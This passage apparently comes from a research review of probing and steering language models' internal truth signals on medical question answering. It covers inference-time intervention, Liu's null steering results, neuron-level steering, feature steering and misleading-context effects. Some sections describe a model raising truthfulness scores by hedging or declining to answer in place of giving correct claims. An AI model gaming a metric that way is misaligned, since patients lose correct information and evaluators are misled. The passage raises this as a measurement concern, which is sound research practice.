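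The last row complicates the result because its direction had a substantial effect despite coming from text with no factual claims. That text ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The direction may have had this effect because true translations are also likely text; truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.95 across these statements. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where the correlation reverses, would better separate truth from likelihood.

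A model's labelling of a statement is also easier to change than a medical answer, because the researchers knew which statement to alter and in which direction. A model answering a patient has to work out which of many possible claims is true.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues (2023) steered models' own answers with a method called inference-time intervention. It works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The method trains a probe on each head's output, selects the heads whose probes are most accurate, and pushes those heads' outputs along a truth direction as the model writes. With this intervention, models gave more truthful answers to TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions.

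The choice of heads assumes that the best place to read a signal is also the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact inside a model does not predict where an edit to that fact will succeed. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, treats that result as an early warning about steering from probes. Marks and Tegmark also point out that earlier researchers had not tested their interventions on data unlike the training data.

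TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer more often. Multiple-choice questions remove that option. When Liu shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along a truthfulness direction on 417 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points from 48.9%, depending on the size of the shift, and none of the gains was significant. Liu changed whole hidden states at one layer, while Li and colleagues changed only selected attention heads, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

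### Steering medical answers away from error

Liu's main experiment focused on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B can usually answer. The model answered each of 10,178 MedQA training questions ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong answers longer than 200 tokens, which were nearly all of them, "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers. They are a sensible target for steering because the model probably has the knowledge it needs. Random guessing among four options would give six or more right answers out of ten only about 2% of the time.

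A linear probe at the last token of a finished answer separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups), but its results section gives the balanced figure as 62.3%. Labelling every error "not overthinking" would have been 66.7% accurate, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking errors. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, was 81.5% accurate, but neither probe tested whether a medical claim was true.

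Liu then used such directions to steer the model on 1,273 test questions. The simplest direction was the average hidden state for correct answers minus the average for one type of failure. Other versions used a probe's weights, several layers at once, hidden states from the end of the question, or combinations of directions. The table shows selected results. Its last two rows are separate from the 29 steering configurations.

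| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for the type of failure detected | −0.2 | No |
| Direction from the 81.5% probe | +1.5 | No |
| Same direction, twice the strength | −3.8 | Yes |
| One direction for all types of failure | −12.1 | Yes |
| Overthinking direction removed | −3.6 | Yes |
| Small trained network edits the hidden state | +2.8 | Yes |

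None of the 29 configurations raised accuracy significantly. Liu summarises their effects as approximately zero, but seven of them lowered accuracy significantly before any correction for the number of tests.

Steering was strong enough to change answers. Based on the published percentages, the configuration in the first row corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 right ones wrong. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers and made the model favour one answer letter. The same code also had a modest effect when used to steer the model towards refusing requests. At the best setting, the model refused 9 of 50 borderline requests instead of 4.

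Steering could still have a small benefit, since the 95% interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if steering added 2.5 points, but that calculation treats the tests as independent, even though they used the same questions and often similar directions.

### Whether the directions are entangled

Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking overlaps with directions the model needs for medical reasoning, so a push along it damages good answers while repairing bad ones. To measure the overlap, Liu averaged the directions for three types of failure into a shared direction s, and calculated how much of each direction v lies outside it:

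specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖²

Here proj(v) is the part of v that lies along s. If v is (3, 1) and s points along the first axis, the part outside s is (0, 1), and the specificity is 1/10, or 0.1. The specificity was 0.119 for overthinking and 0.999 for the direction that controls refusal, which did respond to steering.

This comparison has only two cases, and the shared direction just separates right answers from wrong ones. Overlap with this direction shows that overthinking errors resemble other errors, but not that the direction carries out medical reasoning.

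Removing the direction is a more direct test. Liu removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the overthinking direction, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. When Liu removed each of ten random directions instead, on a subset of 300 questions, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points. This suggests that the model uses something along the overthinking direction. Liu acknowledges that the direction itself could be necessary for correct reasoning, or that it could be entangled with something else that is.

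The random directions were a weak control, however. Fifty directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so deleting a random direction usually removes little. A fairer control would delete a direction that accounts for as much variation as the tested direction but has no known connection with errors.

Results from the small trained network suggest that a more flexible edit might succeed where a fixed push fails. The network learned to move the hidden states of overthinking answers towards the average for correct ones, and it could change each hidden state differently. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. This result needs repeating, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs of the main experiments.

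Liu obtained a larger gain without changing any hidden states. Having the model answer each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. Using a correctness probe to choose among the ten answers gave 70.7%. The internal signal was therefore useful for selecting an answer, even though shifting the hidden states along related directions did not improve the model's answers.

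### Changing individual neurons

Vankadaru and colleagues, whose probes detected wrong medical answers in four models, tried to correct those answers by changing the activity of the individual neurons that the probes read. They steered one layer at a time on the held-out 20% of examples. They tried steering with the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation, and the difference between the means for wrong and right answers. As controls, they changed random neurons, steered along unrelated directions, and ran the procedure at zero strength.

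Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Larger changes did not make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple tests, steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect. Llama-3.1-8B made only 89 errors on one set of nearly 5,000 research questions, so a held-out fifth would contain about 18. Two of the medical models scored close to chance on the exams, so they may have had few correct answers to recover.

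Random neurons are also a poor control here. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons carried nearly the whole error signal, so a random set may contain information about correctness. Changing a few neurons may do little if hundreds of others carry the same information. The result is good evidence that no small group of neurons controls correctness, but weaker evidence that the signal as a whole has no effect on the model's answers.

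The intervention in this study barely affected the output, whereas Liu's changed many answers without favouring correct ones. Liu also cites a clinical triage study by Basu and colleagues (2026), in which internal signals identified hazards with an AUROC of 0.98 but four kinds of intervention failed to use them.

### Steering that did raise accuracy

*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, June 2026) reported a more positive result. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to turn hidden states into lists of features. They looked for features that became active near words typical of reasoning, then increased those features while an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered medical questions.

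| Test | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| MedMCQA accuracy | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| PubMedQA accuracy | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| MedQA reasoning length (tokens) | 1,682 | 1,886 | 2,912 |

The gains were significant on MedQA and PubMedQA but not on MedMCQA. But the features tracked reasoning words instead of truth, and steering did not reduce the number of false claims in the reasoning. On MedQA, a language model counted about 2.6 hallucinations per reasoning text both with and without steering. On MedMCQA, the number rose from 2.2 to 2.4 at steering strength 2. Steering may have made the model work through the questions more thoroughly without improving how it represents medical facts.

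Liu and colleagues argue that extra length did not cause the gains, because longer reasoning was not associated with greater accuracy within each condition. This test could miss a benefit of length, since hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. The researchers left steering random features for future work, so the gains could still come from a general disturbance that makes the model write more.

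The same study found flaws in the test. OpenAI's o1 got 63 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions wrong. The researchers traced all 63 to the question banks they came from and found that 14 lacked a necessary figure and 12 had ambiguities that the banks had since corrected. For example, the correct answer to one question about an infant with a heart murmur was a chromosome deletion, but only the corrected version mentioned tetany, the muscle spasms that point to it.

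These 26 questions account for 41% of o1's errors and about 2% of the test. There could be more flawed questions, because the researchers did not audit those where o1's answer matched the key. A gain of 2.9 points on MedQA amounts to about 37 questions, so flawed questions could matter for effects this small. Liu and colleagues kept all 26 in their steering tests. The flaws affect every condition, but they add noise and can lower the score of an intervention that leads a model to a medically reasonable answer.

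### Misleading context

Changing the prompt also changes hidden states, though less precisely than steering. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or only asserted that the option was correct. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose that wrong option.

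| Model | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with fabricated evidence and to 13% with a bare assertion. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

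These results have two possible explanations. The misleading sentence might make the model represent the false option as true, or the model might still represent it as false but give the answer the sentence suggests. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not read hidden states, so we can't tell from their study which happened.

It does show that the influence can enter the written reasoning before the final answer. The researchers took 40 of the DeepSeek model's reasoning texts that reached the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each text at several points, attached the part before each cut to the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish its answer 30 times. If the wrong answer was still common, the influence must have been in the partial reasoning.

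The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 0.5 after 35% of the reasoning when the misleading sentence contained fabricated evidence, and after 72% when it was a bare assertion. The study did not compare these results with reasoning on questions without a misleading sentence, so the later rise may partly reflect the usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end. It also covered only one model and only cases in which the sentence had a clear effect.

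A probe could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train it on ordinary medical statements, then score the same false claim with and without the misleading sentence, before the model writes any reasoning. If the score stayed low while the answer changed, that would suggest deference. A higher score would suggest that the internal signal had changed, but only if the probe still worked on known true and false claims in the altered prompts. Probes trained on plain facts were barely better than chance on sycophantic answers, so a probe failure could be mistaken for a change in the model's representation.

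### Why an intervention might fail

An intervention may fail because the signal is only a by-product of the error. Liu's probe read finished answers, whose hidden states could contain traces of an error that had already happened, and changing those traces would not necessarily prevent the error. Before the model had started its answer, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. But accuracy fell when Liu removed the direction, and Marks and Tegmark found large effects on simple statements. Both results are evidence against the signal being purely a by-product.

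The intervention may also be too crude. Adding the same truth direction throughout an answer does not distinguish the right option from the wrong ones, and it could make them all look equally true. A better test would change the hidden states over one option at a time. If the model uses the signal to choose, pushing an option towards "true" should make the model choose it more often, and pushing it towards "false" less often. This would work even on questions the model cannot answer, because the test is whether the choice follows the signal.

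Missing knowledge may also explain the result. Pushing the model along a truth direction cannot supply a drug dose that it never learned. Liu designed the overthinking category to exclude such cases, but the steering tests used all 1,273 questions and a setting that made the model's word choices much less random. At that setting, the model got most overthinking questions right. In a sample of its remaining wrong answers to training questions, 69% came from gaps in knowledge, according to the study's automated labels. Many of the errors in the steering tests may therefore have been ones that steering could not correct.

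Missing knowledge and crude interventions seem at least as likely to explain the medical results as the possibility that the truth signal is a by-product. Researchers could reduce the problem of missing knowledge by testing only questions that a model usually answers correctly but got wrong without steering, and the problem of crude interventions by steering each answer option separately. If steering along the truth direction then had no more effect than steering along a well-matched control, the case that the signal is a by-product would be much stronger.

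### Telling a better answer from a more cautious one

Steering can raise a truthfulness score just by making a model hedge. Suppose a reply makes ten medical claims, seven true and three false. After steering, the model replaces all three false claims and four of the true ones with "ask your doctor". The share of true claims rises from 70% to 100%, but the patient now gets three true claims instead of seven.

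Researchers should therefore count correct claims, false claims and refusals separately. A real improvement in accuracy would reduce false claims without removing a similar number of correct ones, and would replace some errors with the right information. If physicians graded the replies from before and after the change blind, with both rewritten in a common style, a more cautious tone would not earn extra points.

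Multiple-choice questions are a useful second test because the model must choose an option and cannot earn a mark by hedging. The gain from changing the representation should exceed the effect of changing unrelated directions that alter the output by a similar amount. It should also exceed the effect of instructing the model to be accurate and careful, since a prompt is easier to use and needs no access to hidden states. Improvement is stronger evidence than damage, because many disturbances can make a model worse.
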